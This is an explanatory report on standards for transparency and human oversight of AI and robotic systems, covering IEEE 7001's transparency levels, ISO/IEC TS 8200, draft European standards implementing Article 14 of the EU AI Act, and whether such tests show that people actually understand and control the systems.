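Logging is also the part of IEEE 7001 that the European reviewers rated highest. Soler Garrido and colleagues scored how well the draft covered the requirements of the proposed AI Act, with 1 for full coverage, and gave it 0.75 for record keeping, 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for transparency and information to users. The scores are expert judgements, and the Act has changed since, but the ranking is plausible because a committee can specify the contents of a log far more exactly than a good explanation.

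### What is known of the other three scales

Winfield and colleagues do not include tables for the public, certifiers or lawyers, but their descriptions of these groups and their two worked examples show some of the levels.

| Level | Public and bystanders | Safety certifiers | Lawyers and expert witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system identifies itself as an autonomous system | Documents showing how the maker verified and validated the system, with a technical specification | Certified quality management, for example to ISO 9001 |
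| 2 | Visible cues to where the sensors are, and public information on what data the system stores and why | Descriptions of the system and of how the maker validated it | An ethical risk assessment |
| 3 | Not described | A high-level model or simulation of the system | Processes of ethical governance |
| 4 | Not described | Not described | Complete audit trails for quality management, risk assessment and governance |

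Level 1 for the public follows a rule, proposed by the computer scientist Toby Walsh in 2016, that an autonomous system should be unlikely to be mistaken for anything else and should identify itself at the start of any interaction. The next levels deal with data, because a robot's sensors can easily record people who never chose to use it.

It is hard to tell from these descriptions how the certifiers' first two levels differ. At some higher level, certifiers may need the source code and everything else required to repeat the maker's tests. For a system that learns, certifiers may also need to know what its training data contain and where the data came from.

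The lawyers' scale mainly rates the manufacturer. A manufacturer with excellent audit trails could reach level 4 even if nobody could explain why its robot had turned left. This suits a court deciding whether the manufacturer was careless, but a buyer could easily mistake the grade for a rating of the robot itself.

### Why some levels were out of reach

The working group chose to make high scores difficult even for a well-designed system of the day. Level 1 contains measures that designers already take or could easily add. The higher levels become steadily more demanding, and some depended on unfinished research. The group tried to allow for advances in the near and medium term, but not for artificial general intelligence or machine consciousness.

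In 2021, levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics. Yet Winfield and colleagues note that SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program from 1972, could already answer the question "Why did you do that?" It could do so because it kept track of its goals as it moved simulated blocks around, whereas a robot whose behaviour comes from a neural network has no such record of goals.

A demanding scale gives designers a goal, but it also includes requirements that assessors have little practice in checking. Soler Garrido and colleagues thought it was unclear how to assess the highest levels systematically, especially those that call for explanations in natural language. They also wanted more precise definitions of words such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible", since two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a manual is detailed. For the AI Act, they preferred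 basic methods that were mature and robust.

A manufacturer can now connect a robot to a language model that fluently answers "why" and "what if" questions, whether or not the answers are true. The definition of transparency requires honest information, but the abbreviated levels describe functions, which a robot can have even if they are unreliable. Level 3 for users may therefore be easier to reach today than level 4 for investigators, although the working group considered both difficult.

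The medical example in the standard's annex has a similar gap. Clinicians are to have interactive information about how a diagnosis system works, and they can ask it "why?" and "what if?". Winikoff and colleagues found nothing in the assessment about how the system derives its explanations, or how anyone would know that the explanations match the actual reasons. Their own scoresheet covers this, as well as whether an explanation comes with an indication of confidence and whether it holds for other cases. They most trust explanations generated directly from the part of the system that made the decision, or from a log of what it did.

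### What "compliant with IEEE 7001" leaves out

To comply, a system needs to reach only level 1 for one group, and a user manual is enough for that. Almost every robot comes with a manual, so almost every robot could comply without any change to its design. With six grades on each of five scales, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible results, counting only the highest level a system reaches for each group. Every result is compliant except a zero on all five scales.

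Winfield and colleagues call the bare statement that a system is compliant misleading. A proper report gives the level for each group and the evidence for it. The groups are independent, so a good result for investigators doesn't imply a good one for users. If results are reported this way, the low threshold for compliance is defensible, because level 1 for a single group may be adequate for a harmless product with a narrow use. But a marketing department could easily advertise a product as compliant without giving its levels. A hospital that wants transparency should write the levels it needs into the contract and leave out the word "compliant".

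### Assessing a robot toy

Winfield and colleagues describe two procedures. A System Transparency Assessment grades a system that already exists, and a System Transparency Specification sets the transparency levels for one that designers have not built yet. They illustrate the assessment with RoboTED, a fictional robot teddy bear that connects to the internet over WiFi, holds conversations through a chatbot, recognises faces with the cameras in its eyes, and can shuffle and crawl.

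The process starts with an ethical risk assessment. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, extends ordinary risk assessment to ethical harm, which it defines as "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being". An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm, and the risk depends on how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. Designers identify the hazards, judge how serious the risks are, and decide what to do about them.

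In *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues applied these steps to the teddy bear and listed 13 hazards. They rated eight as medium and one, the chance that the bear is creepily lifelike, as low. The four rated high were weak security, children being unable to tell when their parents are listening in, parents relying on the bear as a childminder, and "lack of transparency", meaning that without a data log it would be hard or impossible to investigate how the toy had harmed a child. They proposed a secure logger inside the toy that keeps only the most recent few hours of data.

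The transparency assessment assumes that the manufacturer has added the logger. RoboTED then gets the following levels:

- **Users: 1 and 2.** A manual for parents explains the risks, including addiction and hacking, and how to reduce them. There is also an interactive visual guide online for parents and children.
- **Public: 1.** The toy announces that it is a robot when someone switches it on or it wakes from sleep mode.
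- **Certifiers: 2.** It has a certificate under the European safety standard for electric toys, and certifiers can read how the manufacturer validated it.
- **Investigators: 2.** It has the data logger.
- **Lawyers: 2.** They can have the ethical risk assessment.

This is only an outline, but it shows how much judgement a yes-or-no test can involve. Under Walsh's rule, a system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. If a friend arrives hours after the bear has announced itself, a strict assessor might refuse it level 1. The outline also doesn't mention certified quality management, which is level 1 for lawyers in the other worked example. If the lawyers' scale is cumulative, as most of the scales are, the bear doesn't qualify for its level 2.

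The transparency level set for investigators conflicts with privacy. Because the scale is cumulative, level 2 includes the level 1 recording of the robot's surroundings, which for RoboTED means a child's bedroom. The risk assessment recommends deleting personal data sent to the cloud immediately after use. Keeping a few hours of recordings inside the toy is a reasonable compromise, but the relevant recordings will be gone if the parents don't notice a problem until the following week.

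### Specifying a hospital cleaner

The specification example concerns nextVac, an invented company that makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell one to hospitals, clinics and care homes. Its staff visit these places and talk to healthcare staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. They write down the transparency levels the new robot needs, and then an initial product specification. They then carry out an ethical risk assessment using BS 8611. If they find a problem, they go back and revise, repeating this until the design is feasible and deals with the risks and the transparency needs.

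For users, nextVac requires levels 1 and 2, meaning a full manual and an interactive visual guide. It leaves out the "why" and "what if" functions because the cleaner has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. It also requires levels 1 and 2 for the public, so people should be able to tell that the cleaner is a machine, where its sensors are, and what data it stores. Certifiers and investigators get level 3, which for certifiers includes a simulation of the robot. For lawyers, the company chooses level 4, largely because it already has certified quality management, ethical governance and audit trails.

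The company also has to explain why it does not need the higher levels, which Winfield and colleagues consider valuable for users and investigators in particular. It argues that the log need only record the cleaner's high-level decisions, not the reasons for them, because the cleaner has few behaviours and does not learn. Anyone can check that argument later. If nextVac releases an update that lets the cleaner learn its routes, the second reason will no longer hold, and the company should reconsider level 4.

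Another part of the nextVac specification looks harder to fulfil. It says the log will contain no personal data, yet level 3 for investigators includes recording the robot's surroundings for playback, and in a hospital those surroundings include patients. Ordinary video would record personal data, so the designers might have to record only distances and outlines. An investigator could then see that the cleaner hit someone, but not who it was or what that person was doing.

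### How a risk assessment picks the level

Winfield and colleagues want an ethical risk assessment to guide the choice of level for each group. They expect safety-critical systems to need higher levels than a music recommender, but they give no formula for converting a "high" risk into a level. Designers have to work out who needs what information to prevent or investigate a given harm, then find the lowest level that provides it.

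RoboTED shows why the result is open to argument. The high rating for lack of transparency justifies a logger but doesn't settle what it should record. If a child trips over the bear, level 2 is probably enough, because the log would show where the bear was crawling and when. If the chatbot tells her that her parents don't want her, a level 2 log could show what the bear heard and replied, but reasons only appear at level 4. The risk assessment covers psychological as well as physical harm, so there is a fair case for requiring level 4, even though the manufacturer might not know how to provide it.

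IEEE 7001 can do little to ensure the quality of the risk assessment. Winfield and Studley classify BS 8611 as a guideline, a standard that requires no specific course of action. An assessor checking level 2 for lawyers can confirm that the document exists, but a careless assessment that missed the childminder function would pass this check just as a careful one would. The careless assessment would also lead the designers to set the other levels too low.

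### Why the levels do not add up

Adding the five results into one score would be meaningless because the levels are ordinal. They rank systems without measuring how far apart they are. Using the highest level in each group, RoboTED would total 9 (2, 1, 2, 2 and 2) and the cleaner, if nextVac builds it as specified, would total 14 (2, 2, 3, 3 and 4).

The steps on each scale are unequal, so counting each as one point is unjustified. Turning a manual into an interactive guide moves a robot from level 1 to level 2 on the scale for users. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues thought this was perfectly feasible. The next step, to a robot that explains its own actions, was then beyond the state of the art.

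Adding up a robot's levels across groups can produce a ranking that depends on how the committee numbered the levels. Suppose robot A has level 3 for both certifiers and investigators, while robot B has level 1 for certifiers and level 4 for investigators. A ranks higher, with a total of 6 to B's 5. If the committee had labelled its top two levels 6 and 7 instead of 4 and 5, the requirements and their order would be the same, but B would rank higher, with a total of 1 + 6 = 7. A buyer therefore can't rely on the totals to compare the robots. Averages have the same problem, since an average is the total divided by the number of groups.

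Even if the steps between levels were equal, adding the levels for different groups would combine unlike things. A good audit trail doesn't help an investigator who needs a missing log, and an investigator's log doesn't help a bystander find out whether a robot is filming him.

The cleaner can still be ranked against RoboTED, because its specification matches or exceeds RoboTED's level in every group. A and B cannot be ranked this way, so the buyer has to decide whether certifiers or investigators matter more for the intended use. Averaging the levels would hide that decision.

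The order of the levels is easier to defend on some scales than on others. On a cumulative scale, a level 4 system provides everything a level 3 system does and more, so its higher rank is hard to dispute. The ranking on the users' scale reflects the working group's opinion, and a user might well prefer a robot with a thorough manual to one that answers hypothetical questions but has no manual.

### What the drafters found difficult

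Winfield and colleagues admit that they found it hard to judge what designers could achieve in 2021, let alone during the lifetime of the standard, because the field was so young. Deep neural networks were the hardest case, because many people wanted to use them even though they were hard to explain.

They also disagreed about what counts as providing information. A log records events without much interpretation, but most people cannot read it. An explanation is easier to follow, but the system that generates it has to interpret what happened and may introduce errors or bias. The group was also unsure whether to call a neural network transparent, since an engineer can inspect every number in one and still not understand its behaviour.

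The drafters were also unsure which medium was best. A diagram can be clearer than the written or spoken explanations that committees tend to think of, and an alarm is better when everyone nearby has to know at once. In other cases, the drafters could not foresee what people would want the information for. Someone who asks a robot "why did you do that?" may be a beginner trying to learn how it works or an expert trying to establish who is to blame, and the same answer is unlikely to satisfy both. Without knowing the purpose, they struggled to decide what to require and how to measure compliance.

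More transparency can also do harm by giving people too much confidence in a system or by conflicting with privacy or security. RoboTED's explanations might reveal personal information about its owner, for example, and secrecy is often a system's first defence against attackers. These risks are another reason to choose levels through a risk assessment instead of aiming for level 5 everywhere.

All these difficulties were worse because the definitions had to fit every autonomous system and still be precise enough for a yes-or-no answer. A requirement that covers both a vacuum cleaner and a loan recommendation system cannot go into much detail about either. Despite the trouble with neural networks, the drafters think systems that learn are worth assessing, especially if the assessment exposes gaps in their transparency.

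Winfield and colleagues addressed the problem of generality by treating IEEE 7001 as an "umbrella" standard. Later standards, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on, would adopt its definitions and make them more precise for driverless vehicles, healthcare and other fields. They said the appearance of such variants would be one sign of success. IEEE lists no active projects for the working group. It moves standards to inactive status if they go ten years without a revision, so IEEE 7001 must be revised by the end of 2031 to stay active.

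## What do standards on human oversight ask that the overseer be able to do?

The tests in TS 8200 show whether a nurse can take control of the hospital cart, and the user levels in IEEE 7001 show what she can find out about it. A cart could do well on both even if the nurse overseeing it has thirty patients to look after and believes whatever the tablet displays. Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists what overseers of high-risk AI systems, such as this nurse, must be able to do, and committees are now writing standards that would let an assessor check whether they can.

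### The five abilities in Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, sums up the article as a duty to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Paragraph 4 gives the detail, in wording that the German data protection firm DATUREX and the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduce. The system must reach the deployer in a form that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

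- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

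An assessor can test a stop button by pressing it. An overseer's understanding and awareness are harder to test because the provider may never meet the overseer. The law therefore requires the provider to make them possible. A provider that supplies a good manual is not in breach if a bank officer never opens it.

VDE lists "prevention of automation bias", but the Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of the tendency. This is a weaker requirement, because an overseer can know that people trust machines too much and still approve a recommendation without reading it.

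The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves open how much oversight is enough. According to VDE, this depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. VDE also says Article 26 makes deployers responsible for assigning people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system, following the provider's instructions, and suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise.

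The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, relaxed a related duty. Companies must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The regulation left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, so a bank has more leeway over how much most of its employees know about AI than over how much the officer who oversees its loan-scoring program knows.

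### How the European draft starts from risk

The draft standard prEN 18229-3 is meant to turn Article 14 into something a company can follow. According to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the British standards body BSI, the draft contains both requirements and guidance, and mainly addresses organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. BSI invited the public to read the draft and comment, and its page showed four comments. Only the table of contents, which DIN publishes, is still free to read. It shows which topics the draft covers and at what length, but not the requirements.

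The main clause starts with risk scenarios, then covers a "reaction timeframe" and the selection and documentation of measures. This order makes sense because a provider works out what could go wrong, then how long a person would have to prevent the harm, before deciding what kind of oversight would be fast enough.

A nurse who needs 8 seconds to take over the hospital cart cannot stop it within 3 metres, so an arrangement that relies on her will not work if a patient may be that close. If a loan program wrongly rejects an application at noon and the bank posts its letters at 6 p.m., an officer has six hours to intervene.

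Basing the time limit on the hazard would also stop designers from choosing a limit that suits their product, which the free text of TS 8200 allows. But the manufacturer would still write the list of scenarios and could leave out difficult ones.

Two further headings in this part of the draft are "Overload and conflict" and "Review of oversight assignments". An overseer can easily be overloaded. Suppose the bank's program handles 2,000 applications a week and flags one in ten for an officer, who needs 15 minutes for each. She would have 50 hours of work a week. She would either fall behind or spend less time on each file, and a test of the software would not reveal either problem.

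### Three kinds of oversight measure

The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Retrospective review gets about two pages, and each of the others gets about one.

In a retrospective review, a person examines what the system has already done. This suits harm that develops slowly or can be undone. At the bank, an officer might check 50 of the week's 2,000 decisions every Friday. If the program gets 1% of its decisions wrong, 20 of the week's decisions are bad, and her sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. She would need to check about 280 to raise the chance to 95%, and she would still have to recognise the error.

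Alert-triggered intervention requires less attention because the person acts only when alerted. But it works only if the problem is detected first. When the cart misclassified a glass door as open space, no alarm was triggered, so a nurse who relied on alarms would not have known about the error.

An overseer who monitors the cart continuously might notice its wheels slipping against the glass even though no alert covers it. But someone has to keep watching during the long periods when nothing happens, and a nurse with time to do that could carry the medicines herself.

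A provider could combine the three. A loan program, for example, could sensibly use alerts for unusual cases and a weekly sample of ordinary ones, since the sample might reveal what the alerts missed.

### When a person cannot react in time

The draft has a clause on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". It begins on page 14 and the next clause begins on page 15, so it can't be much longer than a page. Only the heading is public. It shows that the committee accepts that some systems act too fast for anyone to stop them, but it doesn't show what a provider must do instead.

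Some automated actions happen too fast for anyone to approve or veto them, such as when a program in an electricity network disconnects a faulty line within a fifth of a second. People can still decide beforehand which lines the program may disconnect, build in an automatic fallback, review each disconnection afterwards, and take the program out of service before the next fault. VDE's account of Article 14 includes constraints that the system cannot override, which matter most in a case like this. The Act requires an ability to intervene only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so this arrangement could well satisfy it.

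Providers could use "infeasible" as an excuse, because how fast a system acts is often a design decision. If the manufacturer had set the cart's speed at 0.3 metres per second instead of 1.2, the cart would cover 2.4 metres during the nurse's 8 seconds and about 6 centimetres while braking, so she could intervene in real time and stop it within 3 metres. A good clause would require the provider to show that a slower or more gradual design would not work either, and the draft's value will depend a good deal on whether its clause does this.

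### Testing for automation bias

The draft's clause on automation bias has one heading for awareness, which Article 14 requires, and another for testing, which Article 14 does not mention. Both headings and the next clause, on helping people interpret the output, start on page 21, so the material on testing takes up less than a page.

A simple test would be to mix known errors into the system's recommendations and count how many the overseers accept. Suppose loan officers assess 100 files without the system, and wrongly approve 6 of the 20 bad applications among them. If similar officers see the same files with the system recommending approval for all 20 bad applications, and approve 14 of them, the system has made their judgement worse. Such a test gives better evidence of how overseers handle automation bias than a signed statement that they have all read about it, which would only show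 awareness.

The freely available text doesn't show whether the draft requires a control group, how many people have to take part, what counts as a pass, or who the test subjects would be. The draft mainly addresses providers, and a provider may sell the same program to forty banks whose officers differ in experience and workload. It would be cheaper for the provider to test its own staff in a quiet room than to test those officers, but the results would be much less informative.

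### Disregard, override, reverse and stop

The draft turns the last two abilities in Article 14 into functional requirements under four headings: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. A person needs one of TS 8200's control points to do most of these. The table uses these four terms in their everyday sense because the draft's definitions are not in the freely available part.

| Function | At the bank | On the hospital cart | Control point needed |
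|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | The officer ignores the score and decides from the file | The nurse ignores the predicted arrival time and fetches the medicine herself | None, if the output is only advice |
| Override | She replaces "reject" with "approve" | She sends the cart to its bay instead of the next ward | A function that accepts her decision and passes it on |
| Reverse | She withdraws a rejection and reopens the application | She calls the cart back with samples it should not have taken | A function that undoes the action, and a record of what came before |
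| Safe state transition | She stops automatic decisions and sends new applications to staff | She presses the red button | A stop switch or function |

Disregarding advice doesn't change the system's state, so TS 8200's tests, which check for such a change, can't measure it. But if the bank's program sends rejection letters automatically, the officer can disregard the score only if a control point holds each letter until she has seen it. An assessor therefore needs to know what happens to an output when nobody intervenes.

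A test of the override function should follow the officer's decision through to its effect. Her "approve" may appear on the screen and then disappear when the program recalculates its scores overnight, or never reach the department that pays out loans.

Reversal is the hardest function to provide, and ISO/IEC warned about irreversible side effects in TS 8200. For example, if a rejection is withdrawn after three weeks, the application is restored, but the applicant has already lost the flat. A useful specification would give the time limit for reversing each kind of output, since after that the overseer can no longer do everything the instructions list.

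Stopping the program is safe only if the bank has enough staff to take over, and no provider can build that staffing into its software. If 2,000 applications a week go to staff who need half an hour for each, the bank needs 1,000 hours of work a week, or 25 full-time officers. Without them, applications pile up and people wait months for an answer, which is surely an unwanted consequence.

The draft seems to address such dependencies in its clause on measures the deployer carries out. The clause's headings cover the conditions for using these measures, their documentation, notifications, and "limitations on residual risk". The last heading suggests a limit on how much risk a provider may leave its customers to guard against. Without such a limit, a provider could make almost any system acceptable on paper by writing in the manual that a competent person should watch it closely.

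### Two reviewers for biometric identification

Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on a station's cameras, has stricter rules. VDE explains that at least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law treats it as disproportionate.

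One of the draft's five parts on this subject concerns the independence of the reviewers. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and they err independently, both will confirm the same false match one time in a hundred. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and always agrees, the rate rises to one in ten, the same as with a single reviewer. Another part calls for technical prevention of unreviewed outputs, so the system would presumably have to withhold a match until the review is complete. That is a yes-or-no requirement, and easier to check than anything the draft could demand about automation bias.

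### The international guidance

ISO/IEC 42105, the guidance that extends TS 8200, has a wider audience than the European draft but less force. According to the scope statement in the Serbian standards institute's listing, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISS, 2025), it applies to all types of organisation throughout an AI system's life cycle. It could therefore help a hospital or bank that uses AI as well as the company that built the system.

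The same ISO/IEC trustworthiness working group is responsible for TS 8200 and ISO/IEC 42105, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025). This should help keep their terms consistent. If ISO/IEC 42105 keeps the terms of TS 8200, a hospital could describe the nurse's role in words the manufacturer's engineers already use.

The free listings give the scope but no table of contents, so they don't show whether the guidance covers reaction times or automation bias, or whether it repeats the European draft's three kinds of measure. Because it is guidance, an assessor could compare a company's practice with its advice but couldn't use it to find that the company had failed a requirement.

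### The records that oversight relies on

A person who reviews decisions after the fact needs a record of what happened. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and two standards are meant to support it. iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a standards shop's page for the November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, has a sample that shows far more of the text than the previews of the oversight documents do, including several pages of requirements.

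The draft copies the definitions of controller, control point and transfer of control from TS 8200. It describes a log entry as typically containing a time, an identifier for its source, an event type, the data and perhaps a severity level. One of its examples is a "user override event". Where applicable, the technical documentation "shall" specify any interaction with human controllers, explain the criteria for choosing which events to log, and describe what the system does if the log runs out of memory. A separate clause covers logging triggered by human oversight, which iTeh's overview describes as manual interventions and audits.

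An assessor can use such a log to reconstruct the nurse's intervention. Four entries would be enough: the alarm at 14:02:10, her taking over at 14:02:18, the pause command a moment later, and the wheels coming to rest at 14:02:20. If the manufacturer records only the pause command, the assessor can't tell that eight seconds passed between the alarm and her taking over.

Entries only "should" have timestamps, but the precision of a timestamp "shall" suit the type of event. Suppose the dispatch software released the cart at 14:02:17 and the nurse took over at 14:02:18. With times in whole seconds, the gap could have been almost nothing or almost two seconds, in which the cart could travel up to 2.4 metres with nobody in control. Timestamps precise to a tenth of a second would show roughly how long the gap was.

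The draft bases the choice of which events to log on risk, and its introduction acknowledges that logging has costs and can slow a system down. It also acknowledges that developers often cannot know what is worth recording until the system is in use. This is reasonable, but the first incident of a new kind may not be logged properly.

A log also records what people do better than how carefully they do it. An officer who reads a file for ten minutes and agrees with the program leaves the same "accept" entry as one who clicks without reading. Recording when an officer opens the file as well as when they click would help distinguish the two, but would mean monitoring employees quite closely.

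The European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international one, ISO/IEC 24970. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes a deliberate division of labour in which ISO/IEC supplies the technical specification and the European committee connects it to the Act. The draft that CEN-CENELEC circulated in May 2026 refers to ISO/IEC 24970 in a way that makes some of that standard's content a requirement. It groups events by legal purpose, such as analysing hazardous situations, detecting substantial modifications and helping the deployer monitor the system. For biometric identification, it also has a heading on recording the people involved in the review, which would let an investigator check whether two people took part.

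### Where the drafts stand

None of these documents had been published at the latest stage on record. The oversight draft is the newest because the committee first planned to cover the subject elsewhere. In February 2026, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) still described prEN 18229-1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight together. ISS dates the approval of a separate third part, titled "Transparency and human oversight", to 11 March. The title no longer mentioned transparency when the draft went out for comment in the summer. VDE's February article points to part 1 for oversight, but part 1 is now a standard on logging.

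The oversight draft also depends on related work, because a provider needs a risk management method before it can identify risk scenarios. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of prEN 18228, dates from May. The table lists it with the quality management standard.

| Document | Subject | Latest stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German public enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 | DIN |
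| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Project began in August 2023; 12-week draft ballot from 24 November 2025; still listed as a draft | DIN, ISS |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Final draft by June 2026 | Smith |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging under the AI Act | Enquiry stage from 28 May to 27 July 2026 | ISS |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft of May 2026 | CEN-CENELEC |
| prEN 18286 | Quality management | Failed its enquiry vote in January 2026; a May draft cites it as a final draft | ETUC, CEN-CENELEC |

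ETUC reports that the quality management draft drew 1,288 comments at enquiry and failed to win enough support, both by number of national members and by population-weighted vote. The committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London to deal with requests to reconsider its answers. A similar result would delay the oversight draft by months.

### When the high-risk duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's July regulation postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as toys and medical devices. The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, give the late arrival of standards as one reason for the delay. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act*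 (2026), an article on a legal blog, notes that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish.

Even with the extra time, there are just under 14 months between the close of the German enquiry and 2 December 2027. In that time the committee has to resolve the comments, the national bodies have to approve the text, and the Commission has to decide whether to cite it. The European version of ISO/IEC 24970 is further along, but iTeh lists its publication date as 14 June 2027, which leaves companies less than six months to adapt their products.

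Many systems will also be exempt for longer, because a system already on the market before the relevant date only has to comply if its design changes significantly afterwards. The recitals extend this exemption to new units of the same model. A bank could therefore buy a loan program in 2029 that has never met Article 14, if the vendor sold the first copy before the relevant date and has not significantly changed the design since. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

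The hospital cart would probably fall outside Article 14. It is a machine, and the July regulation removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are AI standards for machinery, manufacturers may rely on the standards for the AI Act. For the remaining Annex I products, the Commission is to specify by August 2027 where existing safety laws protect people as well as the Act does, and may limit Articles 9 to 15 in those cases. It could limit Article 14 only if the overall level of protection stayed the same.

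### What a harmonised standard would change for a company

At present, a company that sells loan-scoring software has to work out for itself what Article 14 requires. The article is an essential requirement, which CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) defines as a result to attain or a hazard to deal with, without specifying a technical solution. The company chooses a reaction time, invents a test for automation bias and decides what "reverse" means for a rejected loan. It must then persuade an authority that these choices are good enough, and the authority has to judge a different set of choices from each competing company.

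If the Commission cites prEN 18229-3 in the Official Journal, the company can follow the standard's methods and point to the resulting records. The authority then has to presume that the system meets the parts of Article 14 that the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. Lawyers and engineers would have less to argue about, and a bank could ask every vendor for the same evidence. Citation can also affect who carries out the assessment because, according to the July regulation, some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards for all the relevant requirements.

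The presumption would not cover risk management or data quality, for which the company needs other standards. The logging draft alone makes three further documents partly mandatory for anyone who follows it. The presumption also does not apply until the standard is cited. Until then, the committee can still change the August draft, including clauses that a company has built its product around.

The draft helps the bank less than its vendor because it is written mainly for providers. The bank must largely work out for itself how to meet its own duties under Article 26. Even if it buys a program with an excellent override function, it still has to find an officer with the time to read the files and the authority to overrule the score.

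## Does passing these tests mean that people understand and control the system?

A bank could buy loan software that meets every requirement in the European draft, assign a trained officer to oversee it, and keep making the same bad loans, even if nobody cheated. The assessor may have confirmed that the software has an override function without checking that it works, or checked that it works without finding out whether the officer uses it on the right files.

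*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons. The delegation argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise little or no judgement if they press a button by reflex to approve each recommended strike. An inspector would learn nothing about the operator by testing the button.

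### Existing, working and helping

A feature exists if an assessor can find it, works if it does its job when triggered, and helps if users do better with it than without it. The evidence gets harder to collect at each step. A photograph can show that a hospital cart has a stop button, and pressing the button once and measuring the stopping distance can show that it works. To find out whether the button helps, a tester needs nurses, a real or realistically simulated ward, and an estimate of how many collisions would happen without it.

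| Document | Does the feature exist? | Does it work when triggered? | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Yes, at every level | Only if the assessor tries it out | Not tested |
| TS 8200 | Yes | Yes, through functional and non-functional tests | Possibly, as part of validation |
| prEN 18229-3 (draft) | Yes | Yes, for disregard, override, reverse and safe state | One short clause, on testing for automation bias |

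The presence test in IEEE 7001 shows that a transparency function exists. For a "why did you just do that?" function, an assessor presumably has to ask at least one question and get an answer, which also shows that the function runs. But Winfield and colleagues want transparency for users because it "builds and calibrates confidence in the system". Users with calibrated confidence trust the robot when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, and no level on the users' scale requires anyone to measure whether they do.

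TS 8200 goes further because it includes functional and non-functional testing and counts the controller's time as part of the cost of transferring control. A tester who measures the nurse's 8 seconds learns about a person as well as a machine. Validation could go further still, because its headings allow for a trial with nurses, though they don't require one.

The European draft covers the widest range, but in DIN's contents list, only the clause on automation bias has a heading that clearly calls for a test of how overseers behave.

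### Who has used the published standards

There is little public evidence that anyone has graded a real product with IEEE 7001. Two web searches and a search of a large archive of research preprints found no such assessment. Some may well exist, since those searches did not cover medical databases or the news, and manufacturers have no duty to publish their results. Winfield and colleagues wrote that one sign of the standard's success would be its use on real systems. Five years after IEEE approved it, the easiest assessments to find are still their own worked examples of a fictional teddy bear and a fictional vacuum cleaner.

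The nearest real case is a robot that disinfects hospitals. In *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, McGinn, Scott and colleagues combined the risk assessment method of BS 8611 with an "ethics canvas". The abstract mentions both methods but not IEEE 7001, even though Winfield, a co-author, had led the work on that standard.

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) borrows from the IEEE standard without grading any systems. It sets out a way to argue that a system is ethically acceptable, and its definition of transparency matches IEEE's. It separates the visibility of people's decisions during development from the visibility of what happens inside the machine. It also warns that a developer can give people so much information that they overlook the developer's bad intentions. Presence tests can't address this problem, because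 a check for whether a manual exists would pass even a two-thousand-page one.

IEEE also has certification criteria for accountability, transparency and bias, but they date from December 2019, two years before it approved IEEE 7001. Soler Garrido and colleagues call them a completely different type of document, with outcome-based criteria for certifying products and services, and think they could one day help verify compliance with the AI Act. A certificate based on the 2019 criteria doesn't give a product a level on any of IEEE 7001's five scales, although later versions of the certification programme may draw on the finished standard.

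National standards bodies have adopted TS 8200 quickly. New Zealand sells it as SNZ TS ISO/IEC 8200:2025, and Canada as CSA ISO/IEC TS 8200:2026. The Gulf states approved GSO ISO/IEC TS 8200:2025 on 14 October 2025, and DPS (2025), the Albanian standards body, published an identical version nine days later. A hospital in Auckland or Toronto can now cite a national document in a contract. A national body can adopt a specification without trying it on a machine, so these adoptions are evidence of interest in the text but not of experience with the tests.

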